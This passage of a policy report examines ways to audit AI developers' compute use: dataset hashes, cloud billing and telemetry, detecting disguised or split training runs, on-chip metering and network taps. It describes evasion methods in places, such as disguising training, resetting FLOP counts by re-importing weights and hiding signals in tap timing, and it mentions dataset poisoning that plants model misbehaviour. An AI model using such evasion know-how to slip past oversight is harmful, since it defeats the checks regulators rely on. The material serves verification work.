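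These tests are very small. Vandendriessche and colleagues used one machine with a single RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers. Their platform handles only classification and regression, such as sorting images or predicting a number from a table, and they call it a proof of concept that is not ready for production. The platform also signs everything with one key, so anyone who stole it could forge any record.

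The bigger obstacle to using this design at a frontier company is that users cannot run their own code. The platform can certify a training job only because it controls every step. Researchers at the large developers constantly write new training code and run it on chips that their employer owns or rents, with no neutral party in between. Vandendriessche and colleagues recognise the trade-off and hope that secure hardware will eventually allow more freedom. They describe three other systems, Atlas, Laminator and AICert, that already rely on such hardware, but object to its cost, its dependence on particular suppliers and its history of security flaws.

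*Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (Morrison, 2025) presents a commercial product of this kind from EQTY Lab, the startup where Morrison works. The product chains hashes to record which data and code each step used, who ran the step and where. An auditor can inspect this record without seeing the model or the data. The company reports a computing overhead of 10%, based on one demonstration with a medical imaging model. If that held for the whole example fleet, record-keeping would use the equivalent of 10,000 chips, which is hard to justify when hashing files takes so little computing. A developer might still accept the overhead for a few sensitive runs.

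### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach to training data by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the minimum they must disclose. The template begins with the developer, the model, and the types and overall size of the training data. According to datos.gob.es (2025), a Spanish government site, the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market on that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

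The summary is meant for people who would never see the data itself. A publisher, for example, can use it to judge whether a developer may have copied its articles. It also supports the enforcement of copyright and data protection law. But it includes no cryptographic hash of the dataset, so a reader who later obtained the data could not tell whether the summary described that dataset or a cleaned-up version. The template asks for links to earlier versions of the summary, but these help readers follow revisions only if the developer lists them all.

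A dataset commitment fixes the exact content but, unlike a public summary, is meaningless to a reader without the data. If a developer printed the dataset's root in its public summary, a court or regulator that later obtained the files could confirm that they were the ones the summary was supposed to describe. This would add one line to the summary and reveal no trade secrets.

### Why a matching hash is not enough

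An auditor can use a matching hash to confirm that a file is the same as the one deposited, but not that the developer was allowed to use it. For example, researchers at Stanford found many images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection widely used to train image models, and every exact copy of that collection would have passed a hash check.

A hash doesn't show whether the data was good when it was hashed. Someone can poison a dataset by adding examples that teach a model to misbehave in certain situations. If they do this before the developer computes the hash, the poisoned version becomes the official one. AIBoMGen checks that a dataset has the right structure, but Vandendriessche and colleagues warn that harmful data in a valid format would get through. To catch it, someone has to read samples of the data or test the model for its effects.

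Completeness is the hardest to establish. Suppose the developer commits to 40 trillion tokens but trains on 41 trillion. Every file the auditor requests will match its hash, because the extra trillion tokens are not on the list. Training on them would add about 1.7 million chip-hours, which the auditor could in principle notice in the accounts. But that is only 2.5% of the run, and a fall in utilisation from 40% to 39% would explain it just as well.

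## Checking the log against cloud providers' records

A false entry in a developer's log is easier to catch when someone outside the company has recorded the same hours of chip use. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider keeps such a record for billing. The provider and the developer have opposite interests in that record, because the provider loses money on any hours it leaves out and the developer will dispute charges for any hours it didn't get.

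Suppose the example developer owns 70,000 of its H100-equivalents and rents the other 30,000. The provider's records for the fortnight should show 30,000 × 336 = 10.1 million chip-hours. If they show 10.8 million, the developer is renting about 2,000 chips that are missing from its list. That is more than enough to break its promise if it uses them all for stronger models.

The auditor should get these figures directly from the provider, since a developer could alter an invoice. The developer could also omit a provider. To find omitted providers, the auditor can go through the developer's payments or ask every large provider whether the developer is a customer.

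### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses privacy policies and conversations with cloud providers to list what providers know about their customers.

| Record | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details | Yes | Yes, in part | Whether several accounts belong to one company |
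| Chips rented and hours | Yes, for billing | Hardly | Total chip-hours in the log |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently | Whether a job looks like training |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Yes, but the job runs less efficiently | How many FLOP a job used |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Not applicable | What a job was for |

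Providers also measure how much data a customer stores and moves in or out of the cluster. But they don't normally look at the data unless the customer agrees, the law requires it, or they have to fix a fault. A provider could therefore confirm that a job had 400 chips for six hours, but not that it was safety research. An invoice also doesn't show whether the chips were busy, because reserved chips usually cost the same when idle.

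How much the provider sees also depends on the type of rental. Under a "bare metal" contract, the customer rents whole servers and installs all the software. The provider still controls the network and knows how many hours the servers were rented, but any readings from inside the chips would have to pass through the customer's software.

### Record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

The idea of using these records to enforce AI rules comes largely from Heim and colleagues, who compare cloud providers to banks. Governments already require banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious payments. A cloud provider would have three similar jobs, in addition to protecting models from theft.

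As a record keeper, the cloud provider would store data on each large customer's usage and hand it over when the law requires. As a verifier, it would check the customer's identity and whether the customer's usage matches what it declared. For example, if a customer said it was training several small models, the provider would look for signs of a single large one. As an enforcer, the provider would refuse or cut off service, for instance until a developer proved it had notified the government of a large training run.

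Record keeping would change the least, since providers already do most of it. Enforcement would be much harder on them. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a customer renting 30,000 chips pays more than $500 million a year, and few providers would cut off such a customer on suspicion alone.

### Telling training from inference

A provider can often tell training from inference without reading any data. In a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate and exchange results in step. They are busy at a fairly constant rate and send a lot of data to one another, but little to the outside world. When a model serves customers, requests arrive from outside and the load rises and falls with demand.

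Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that used such patterns to distinguish AI jobs across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. They warn that real clusters use more varied hardware and software than these studies covered. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be detected when the customer tries to hide it. They ran 162 workloads on nine Nvidia chip models and read nine standard counters, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest as training.

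Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. The classifier averaged 95% accuracy on types of disguise it had not been trained on, but only 43% to 87% when the evader had studied how an earlier version worked. Training spread over several chips was the hardest to hide, with detection rates of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips, although the largest test used only eight. The results also depend on the customer being unable to forge the counter readings, which is a reasonable assumption when the provider controls the operating system but not under a bare-metal contract.

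Even a small error rate produces many false alarms if the provider checks every job. Suppose it hosts 20,000 jobs a fortnight, including 20 that are hidden training, and the classifier's error rates hold for whole jobs. The classifier would flag all or nearly all of the 20, along with about 610 legitimate jobs. If the provider checked only the 40 jobs that used more than 1,000 chips, it could expect about one false alarm. The provider should therefore filter by size first, which it can do from billing records alone.

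A provider can also monitor a whole building's power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, as chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. In simulations where the training was not disguised, their method detected it in at least 96% of five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Over a full day, it still caught at least 87% of the runs that used the best disguise they found. In small experiments, training an equally good model with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute.

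These results come from simulated data centres in which one job used 90% of the AI chips' peak power. Jobs could be much harder to identify in a cloud building with many customers. Other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, reached 97% accuracy on real hardware with a probe on a single chip's power supply, but no provider has such probes on all its chips.

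Scher and Thiergart doubt that coarse signals would be enough against a state trying to deceive. They suggest limiting the network instead. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but only a slow one to the outside, enough for text but not for the updates that a large training run has to share. Sending a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, takes only 4 megabytes a second. At that speed, one full set of updates for a model with 2 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take about 12 days to send. Loading a new model of that size would take just as long, so the operator would need a faster, supervised way to do it.

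Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from inference would settle only part of the example developer's claim, because some inference counts as work on stronger models and some safety research involves training. The provider's signals are most useful when the log lists a group of chips as serving customers but their network traffic looks like training, because the auditor then knows which entries to read first.

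### Splitting a job to stay below a limit

In compute structuring, a developer divides or disguises an AI job so that no single part reaches a reporting limit, much as some people split a large bank deposit into smaller ones to stay below the amount that banks must report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud providers could detect this by combining their records. Their argument relies on five assumptions, some more plausible than others.

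| Assumption | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run | Doubtful: 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, a tiny fraction of the world's supply |
| Providers can record the hardware, hours, traffic and power of each job | Well, though not all providers collect readings from individual chips |
| Providers know who their customers are | Well for established companies, less well for shell companies |
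| Providers share data on large jobs with each other or with a regulator | Poorly: this would take new laws or an agreement between providers |
| Developers want to finish training within about 18 months | Well: a typical run takes about 100 days |

Their method has two steps. First, each provider compares every job with limits on total operations, operations per second, and the network speed between servers. The provider classifies a job as training if it exceeds all three limits or if the customer declares it as training. A job that exceeds only one or two limits is classified as possible training. Because small jobs can add up, the limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold. For a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴.

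In the second step, the providers or a regulator collect all of each customer's flagged jobs. They add together jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is too high, somebody inspects the customer.

Suppose a company divides a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally between three providers. Each job is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below California's threshold of 10²⁶. But all three jobs are far above 10²⁴, so all three providers flag them, and adding them up gives the size of the full run. This works only if the providers know that they have the same customer. If the company used three shell companies, they would appear to be three separate customers. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend the deeper checks that banks make on risky clients, including finding out who ultimately owns them.

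The speed limit is meant to catch training runs that are spread over a long time. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that anyone who stayed under it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model, which would be out of date by then. For 10²⁶ FLOP over three years, the limit works out at about 2,600 H100s running at 40% utilisation. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections to avoid missing a dangerous run, and they expect few because so few companies can afford frontier training. But the limit would flag everyone who rents a few thousand chips, and many more companies now do that for innocent reasons.

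Seferis and Fist argue that a customer trying to disguise a training job can add fake activity but cannot remove the computing and traffic that training needs. However, they admit that providers would see no link between the jobs if separate sites could train almost independently and combine their results at the end. Experiments have reduced the traffic between sites by a factor of 500, but only for models of up to a billion parameters on four servers with eight chips each. Seferis and Fist expect that a frontier-scale version would still exchange noticeable amounts of data at regular intervals.

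The paper does not test the method on real or simulated records, so the method's error rates are unknown. "Likely feasible" is a fair description of the plan, whose hardest requirement is the political one of getting competitors to share data.

The example developer would gain nothing by splitting up a job, because its promise covers the whole fleet, so it would have to hide an entire account.

### What governments have required

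The US came close to adopting part of this plan. The 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report any foreign customer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. In early 2024 the department proposed rules to implement this. US providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of all foreign customers, an approach banks call "know your customer". A government advisory committee had objected that such broad checks would do little to prevent cyberattacks and would harm privacy and make US providers less competitive.

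The proposed rules did not cover American customers. The order instead required those customers to report their own large training runs. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to identify domestic customers too, but only those renting enough compute to train a frontier model.

The reports on training runs lost their legal basis when the order was revoked in 2025. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The 2024 proposal has apparently not taken effect, since the bill would add little if providers already had a general duty to report.

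A narrower rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to certain foreign companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Those companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

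To know whether it needs a licence, a data centre operator has to find out who ultimately owns its customers and roughly how much compute each one uses. An auditor would want this information too. But the rule concerns who the customer is, not what it trains, and it doesn't help an auditor who is checking an American developer.

The EU's AI Act relies on developers' own compute estimates, and the closest EU reporting requirement for data centres concerns energy. Heim and colleagues note that data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use, data traffic and stored data, starting with figures for 2023. These reports cover each data centre as a whole, so they could help check its capacity but not what any one customer did there.

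In 2024, Heim and colleagues also listed the UK and China among the governments trying to impose reporting requirements on AI companies and cloud providers. A foreign inspectorate would still have reason to distrust a Chinese provider's records, because a 2017 law obliges Chinese companies to assist the country's intelligence services when told to.

### The privacy objection

Cloud customers pay providers to keep their affairs confidential, and many would object if a provider studied their usage for a regulator. Foreign customers also worry about US surveillance. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to get access to more than 40,000 Microsoft accounts. The EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the US because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Customers who dislike the rules might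 move to a country without them.

Aggregate records would often be enough. To check the example developer's log, the auditor needs to know only how many chips of each type the developer rented each day, which fits on a single page. The developer can authorise the provider to release these figures, so the check needs no new law and doesn't involve other customers' records.

Detecting compute structuring requires more data, because somebody has to compare many customers' records. Seferis and Fist propose replacing customers' names with code numbers. Heim and colleagues propose limiting the scheme to the few companies that can train frontier models, and having providers report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. If a customer is in an allied country, the provider could report to that country's government.

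Identifying customers by code number gives little protection when only a handful of companies rent 30,000 chips at once. A competitor who saw the figures could guess which company it was and perhaps when its next model was due, so the regulator would have to keep even the totals secret. Classifying jobs also requires more detailed measurements than an invoice contains, and Heim and colleagues warn that some of these could expose details of the customer's data. The reply on privacy is therefore convincing for checking total chip-hours, but weaker for checking what the chips did.

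### When the developer is its own provider

Provider records are good evidence only if the provider is independent of the developer. Google builds data centres for its own AI models, so its cloud business would be checking its parent company. Heim and colleagues also name OpenAI's ties with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon. A provider with a stake in a developer profits when the developer gets ahead, which gives both a reason to file false reports.

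In the example, the provider's records cover only the rented 30% of the fleet, and nobody invoices the developer for the 70,000 chips it owns. The developer can make the provider's records match the log perfectly by keeping all the forbidden work on its own chips. An auditor who finds no discrepancy in the rented part should not assume that the log is equally accurate for the rest.

Heim and colleagues would at least require a company to treat its own AI teams as customers, so that it cannot avoid the rules by calling the work internal. The cloud division would then keep the same records on the company's researchers as on any other customer. This would make it harder for a research team to hide work from its own management, but the chief executive could still order both divisions to falsify their records. For that case, they suggest whistleblower protections, direct inspections, and restrictions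 on partnerships between developers and providers. They also want regulators to learn from the supervision of companies that run their own banks.

If a developer sells cloud services, an auditor can check its log against its customers' records as well. For example, if the developer claims that an insurance company was using 5,000 of its chips, the auditor can ask the insurer for its bill. This would expose research disguised as cloud sales, but not research on chips that the developer reports as idle or as running its own products.

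## Metering inside the chip

A record made inside the chip could cover chips that no cloud provider bills for, including those the developer reports as idle. Proposals range from changing the chip's firmware to adding a second processor sealed in beside it.

### Snapshots of the weights

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed the earliest of these designs. At random moments, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, briefly freezes the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the developer's own storage. In a large training run, each chip holds only part of the weights. The firmware also hashes the copy and stores the hash in on-chip memory that only the firmware can write to. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew when the next snapshot was due could load harmless weights just before it.

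The developer also keeps a transcript of every training run, with its settings, its training data in the order used, and regular checkpoints. When inspectors pick a chip, the developer must supply the weights that match the hash and the transcript of the run that produced them. The inspectors then test the transcript, for example by rerunning short stretches of the training. They also check the chip's serial number and look for signs of tampering. A developer that doesn't want foreign inspectors in its building can send the chip to a neutral site.

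The inspectors need only one incriminating chip from each forbidden run. Suppose a rule forbids runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer secretly continues a run to twice that size. Snapshots from the first half aren't evidence of a violation, because the developer could have stopped at the limit. Shavit assumes the chips work at peak speed, which favours the evader because the run then needs the fewest chips. At that speed, the second half takes 1.16 million chip-days, or 5,000 chips for about 230 days.

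A chip drawn at random from the example fleet has a 5% chance of being one of the 5,000. If the firmware takes a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 95% chance (1 − e⁻³) of taking at least one in 30 days. Each inspection therefore has a 4.75% chance of finding evidence. Inspectors must check 48 chips for a 90% chance of catching the run, because 0.9525⁴⁸ is just under 0.1. The run lasts for more than seven 30-day periods, so inspecting seven chips per period is enough.

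Shavit's general formula is:

chips per period ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−fM)))] × M ÷ T

Here p is the desired chance of detection, H is the FLOP performed beyond the limit, a is the FLOP one chip performs per day, and C is the number of chips in the fleet. T is the length of the run in days, M is the length of the inspection period, and f is the number of snapshots per chip per day. An evader gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then get more chances to detect the run. The table gives Shavit's results for H100s, with a 90% chance of detection and 30-day inspection periods.

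| FLOP beyond the limit | H100s needed to finish in a year | Inspections per year, fleet of 100,000 | Inspections per year, fleet of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

The method works well for frontier training but badly for small runs. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

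The same snapshots could help with the promise in the example, although Shavit does not suggest this. The fleet would produce about 140,000 snapshots a fortnight, each showing what one chip was doing at a random moment. An auditor who traced 6,000 of them to their jobs could estimate the share of chip time used for stronger models to within about one percentage point. The auditor would still have to judge the purpose of each job.

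Snapshots slow a training run because the other chips have to wait while one chip takes a snapshot. If each snapshot takes a second, a run on 5,000 chips loses 500 seconds a day, or 0.6%. A run on 50,000 chips loses nearly 6%, so large runs would need to take snapshots less often. The developer also has to store the transcripts, which include checkpoints that can take up terabytes each.

The firmware has to find the weights in memory, but where they are stored depends on the developer's code. The firmware also can't reliably tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Until somebody solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips from monitoring, and a developer could use those chips to hide training runs.

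### Signed reports from chips already on sale

Some AI chips can already report which software they are running. When such a chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks the firmware for the manufacturer's signature and blocks any firmware without a valid one. The security hardware then records hashes of the software the chip loads and signs the record with the chip's private key, the same kind of key that location checks use. The auditor compares the hashes in this signed record, called an attestation, with those of approved software. If the auditor sends a random number for the chip to include, the developer can't pass off an old attestation as new.

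A start-up report doesn't cover what happens afterwards. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes products that extend the report by adding a temporary key to the signed record. This key signs any code and data that the developer loads for training.

Confidential computing also encrypts data so that only an approved program can use it. An auditor and a developer could agree on a test program and each supply a secret input, such as the auditor's test questions and the developer's model. The hardware would sign the result without revealing either side's input to the other. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

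Baker and colleagues describe how such features could produce a workload certificate, a signed record of what a job did:

1. Before the job starts, the developer declares whether it is training or inference, and where in memory the weights and data will be.
2. The system software checks the declaration against the code and the activity on the chips. In training, for example, the memory declared as weights should keep changing.
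3. The chip signs a certificate that identifies the code, the data and the resulting model, along with the chip-hours used.
4. The auditor checks the signature. If more evidence is needed, the auditor tests the logged data on secure hardware without taking a copy.

The second step is the hardest. A developer could disguise a model's weights as ordinary output, or generate training data inside the cluster so that it never appears as an input. Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an open research problem.

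A developer could also withhold a certificate. To make this detectable, the chip can keep a count of its certificates in storage that the developer can't edit. If the count is 212 and the auditor has received 211, one is missing. The auditor can also add up the hours. A fortnight has 336 hours, so if a chip's certificates and verified idle time cover only 300, the other 36 belong in the unexplained share. Each certificate should list all the chips in the cluster, or the developer could mix in chips that keep no records.

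By mid-2025, according to Baker and colleagues, Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore had all introduced or announced versions of confidential computing. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described Nvidia's version as an early release that worked on a single server with an AMD or Intel processor but not across several servers, which limited its use for large-scale training. Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would support larger jobs. An auditor should therefore check what the exact chip and server support before relying on their certificates.

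In 2025, researchers with physical access to the hardware broke commercial confidential-computing protections. A prover that owns the building has the same access, with unlimited time and spare chips to practise on. If it extracts one chip's key, it can sign reports about software that never ran. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia does not claim protection against sophisticated physical tampering. They think signed reports may be enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. If the prover were a state, inspectors would also need seals, cameras or other evidence that nobody had opened the machines.

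Repairs can be expensive too, because a firmware update can fix some flaws but not those in the circuits. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious design, which Petrie and Aarne call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), moves the meter out of the AI chip and into a small "guarantee processor" that monitors it. A secure enclosure surrounds both. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the enclosure passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt it. For existing servers, Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part to modify or replace, because it already handles the traffic between servers. A server's management module might be easier to swap, but it is not on the main data path, so an evader could more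 easily feed it false readings.

The enclosure can be tamper-evident, so that a later inspection would reveal a break-in. It could also respond immediately, erasing the keys or destroying the AI chip with a surge of voltage when sensors detect a cut in a fine conducting mesh. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and an attacker might get in through any opening for air or coolant.

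Petrie and Aarne work through an example of counting the FLOP behind a model trained on many chips. Each chip starts with its memory cleared and its counter at zero. Its guarantee processor keeps a list of FLOP counts, one for each chip whose work could have influenced its data. Whenever the chip sends data, the guarantee processor attaches the list. The recipient adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the higher count for those already there.

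| Event | Chip A's list | Chip B's list |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 FLOP and sends the result back | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| A performs another 500 FLOP | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

A's final result took 3,500 FLOP in total. With only a running total, B would have sent back 3,000. A would have added this to its own 2,000 and recorded 5,000, counting its first 2,000 twice. The separate lines prevent this, and the list for 100,000 chips would take up only about 3 megabytes.

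A chip could also keep computing after it sends the list but before it finishes sending the data. The guarantee processor therefore adds an allowance for this computation in advance and stops the transmission if the chip exceeds it.

Data from outside is a bigger loophole. A developer could save a half-trained model, re-import it as "data" and restart the compute count at zero. Petrie and Aarne propose hashing all incoming data and requiring either an auditor's statement about its origin or a long delay. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month delay, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in stages.

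The count may also leave out work whose results never leave the chip, such as failed attempts to generate synthetic data. The European Commission's rules include the compute used for rejected samples, so a model's certificate could understate its total under those rules.

To check a claim about the whole fleet, the auditor could instead add up the readings from each chip's counter. The counter includes discarded work, so if it doesn't move, the chip was idle. But the readings come from the AI chip's internal counters, its instructions or its power use. If they come from the internal counters, the auditor is trusting the AI chip again.

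### What each design requires

The table compares what the auditor has to trust, what each design costs and when it could be ready.

| | Weight snapshots | Signed reports from existing chips | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Signs only firmware that takes snapshots | Supplies honest firmware and protects its signing keys | Matters less if the processor comes from another supplier |
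| Factory | Builds in no way to switch off the snapshots | Builds the chip as designed | Builds the processor to a public design, which inspectors can check by scanning samples |
| Firmware | Finds the weights, and the developer can't return to an older version | Usually secret | Open to inspection, and several parties can share control of updates |
| Keys | In the chip, which inspectors check for damage | In the chip, with limited physical protection | In the enclosure |
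| Cost | Pauses, storage and inspections | Mostly software and some lost speed | $10 million to $100 million for development, plus hardware for every server |
| Readiness | Needs new firmware and better tests of transcripts | Available for small jobs | Two to four years if it fits existing servers |

The development cost and timing in the last column are April 2025 estimates by Petrie and Aarne, who suggest that developers might accept a 1% to 2% increase in data centre costs, or 5% if regulation required it. Encrypting traffic between an AI chip and the wider network would take about 0.5% of an H100's computing power.

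Building the guarantee processor into new AI chips would be more secure but would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would replace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after work begins. In their more general survey, Scher and Thiergart estimate one to five years for tamper-proof chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the flexHEG is feasible but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security.

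### Chipmakers' objections

Chipmakers have security reasons to resist. A component that can read a chip's memory gives attackers a new target, and one that can disable the chip is even more dangerous. Baker and colleagues add that security features can reduce a chip's speed and delay its release. The Semiconductor Industry Association has already objected that location requirements are untested, and a guarantee processor would be a much larger change.

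A meter doesn't need the power to disable chips, however. Petrie and Aarne say that only enforcement requires it, and that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification. They would also publish the guarantee processor's design so that outsiders could search it for backdoors, but this would not reveal flaws in the secret parts of the AI chip.

Metering could reduce foreign sales if customers avoid chips that another government might monitor or disable. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote disablement. Shavit argues that metering could instead restore sales, because governments that can't verify how a chip is used may ban its export. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, likewise expect metering to make broad exports feasible. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that chips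 that report their location would help owners show that they had not diverted them. The effect on sales probably depends on the market, since buyers facing an export ban may welcome a metered chip even if those with a free choice prefer one without a meter.

### Is tamper evidence enough?

Ansari's April 2026 review rates the maturity of 20 hardware mechanisms. Ansari found that regulators can already use cloud records and physical inspections, but that on-chip metering and proof of how a model was trained, which a treaty would need most, still require years of research. Ansari estimates that development will take 18 months to four years and widespread deployment another four. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to insist on the new features.

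Ansari would accept chips that can be broken into, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. The IAEA applies the same standard to nuclear material. A state laboratory could cut open a chip and edit its circuits, but it could hardly do this to thousands of chips. For cooperative companies, Ansari would start with the performance counters already in Nvidia's chips, although firmware can access them and they offer little protection against cheating. Enclosed guarantee processors would come later, for international agreements.

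Cankaya recommends giving much lower priority to any AI chip or general-purpose processor that two rival states must both trust. Researchers have shown that a factory can plant a backdoor by changing the distribution of impurities in the silicon, without adding any circuits. Even an electron microscope can hardly detect such a backdoor. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya also doubts that rival states would trust a commercial vendor to resist foreign governments, or even its own.

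The disagreement depends on whether the cheating happens before or after the chip leaves the factory. Tamper evidence can show that a chip was altered afterwards, but it can't reveal a backdoor that was there from the start. Ansari accepts that a supply-chain attack is the more serious threat from a state. Baker and colleagues suggest taking apart random samples of chips layer by layer and comparing them with the published design. This is more practical for a small guarantee processor than for a whole AI chip, but it could still miss a backdoor made by altering the impurities in the silicon. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* finds that no single countermeasure is sufficient, and proposes several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips.

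Ansari's standard is reasonable for an American auditor checking an American developer, because the auditor has little reason to think Nvidia built its chips to help that developer cheat. Cankaya's objection is much stronger between the United States and China. American inspectors might believe reports from an American-designed chip in a Chinese data centre, but the Chinese operator would worry about what else the chip was sending. Chinese inspectors would have little reason to believe the same chip's reports from an American data centre. Cankaya would therefore let each side use processors it trusts and compare their results, so that both would need to inspect only simple parts, such as the glass splitters that copy an optical signal.

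## Metering from outside the chip

A verifier who doubts the AI chips' own reports could instead tap the network cables, clamp sensors around the power cables, or make the servers fill their memory with random numbers and prove that they did. All three methods can be added to existing data centres. They don't depend on accurate reports from the chips, but they require guards, cameras and inspections, because someone could bypass a tap by laying a second cable.

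### Following a request through a network tap

Cankaya's design for verification between rival states relies mainly on network taps, which copy or hash the traffic on a data cable. Every cable that connects a group of AI servers to the outside world would have one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues describe the device in detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). A group that serves customers can be as small as a few hundred chips, because the heaviest traffic between chips stays inside it. For a training run, the group might have to include the whole cluster.

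Suppose a customer asks the example developer's model to summarise a contract, and the answer is 70 tokens long.

1. The request arrives encrypted. A gateway at the edge of the data centre decrypts it and sends it towards the servers.
2. On its way it passes through the tap, which hashes the content. The tap also overwrites parts of the packet headers, the address labels on each piece of traffic.
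3. A server runs the model and sends the answer back through the same tap, typically one token at a time. Each token travels in a wrapper of about 200 bytes.
4. The tap hashes the outgoing packets in groups of a fixed size. It has no information about where one answer ends and the next begins.
5. The hashes leave on an optical fibre that a splitter divides between the developer and the verifier. Each party notes the arrival time by its own clock.
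6. The developer computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and checks that they match. It keeps the traffic and notes in a manifest which hashes cover this request.

If each packet holds one token and each hash covers 150 packets, the contract summary will probably share a hash with another customer's answer. For example, if a 120-token answer goes out just before the summary, the first hash covers all of that answer and the first 30 tokens of the summary. The second hash covers the summary's other 40 tokens and whatever comes next. The manifest has to record where the summary starts and ends so that the developer can find the right packets later.

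Months later, the verifier can pick hashes at random and challenge the developer to explain them. The developer puts the original packets, the manifest entries and the job's settings into a secure environment inside its own data centre, where computers hash the packets again and re-run the work. A developer that can't produce packets matching the hash fails the challenge. The verifier can also recheck old hashes with better software, so a cheater has to evade tools developed later as well.

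### Why only hashes leave the site

The traffic contains customers' conversations and may contain code or model weights. As with the developer's log, the verifier therefore gets only hashes.

But the verifier could guess very short records, just as it could guess short log entries. If every hash covered a single token in a predictable wrapper, the verifier would have to try only the 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month, enough to guess any meaningful sequence of fewer than about seven tokens. They recommend sending at least ten tokens in each wrapper, or hashing about 100 packets together.

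The developer also has to know that the verifier's tap sends out only the hashes. The splitter gives the developer a copy of everything on the fibre, and the developer can compute the hashes itself, so it would notice any extra bits. The tap could still hide a message in the exact timing of its signals, or in some property of the light that the developer's receiver does not detect. So the developer adds its own device, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends the hashes on at set times. A second splitter lets the verifier check that this device did not change the hashes.

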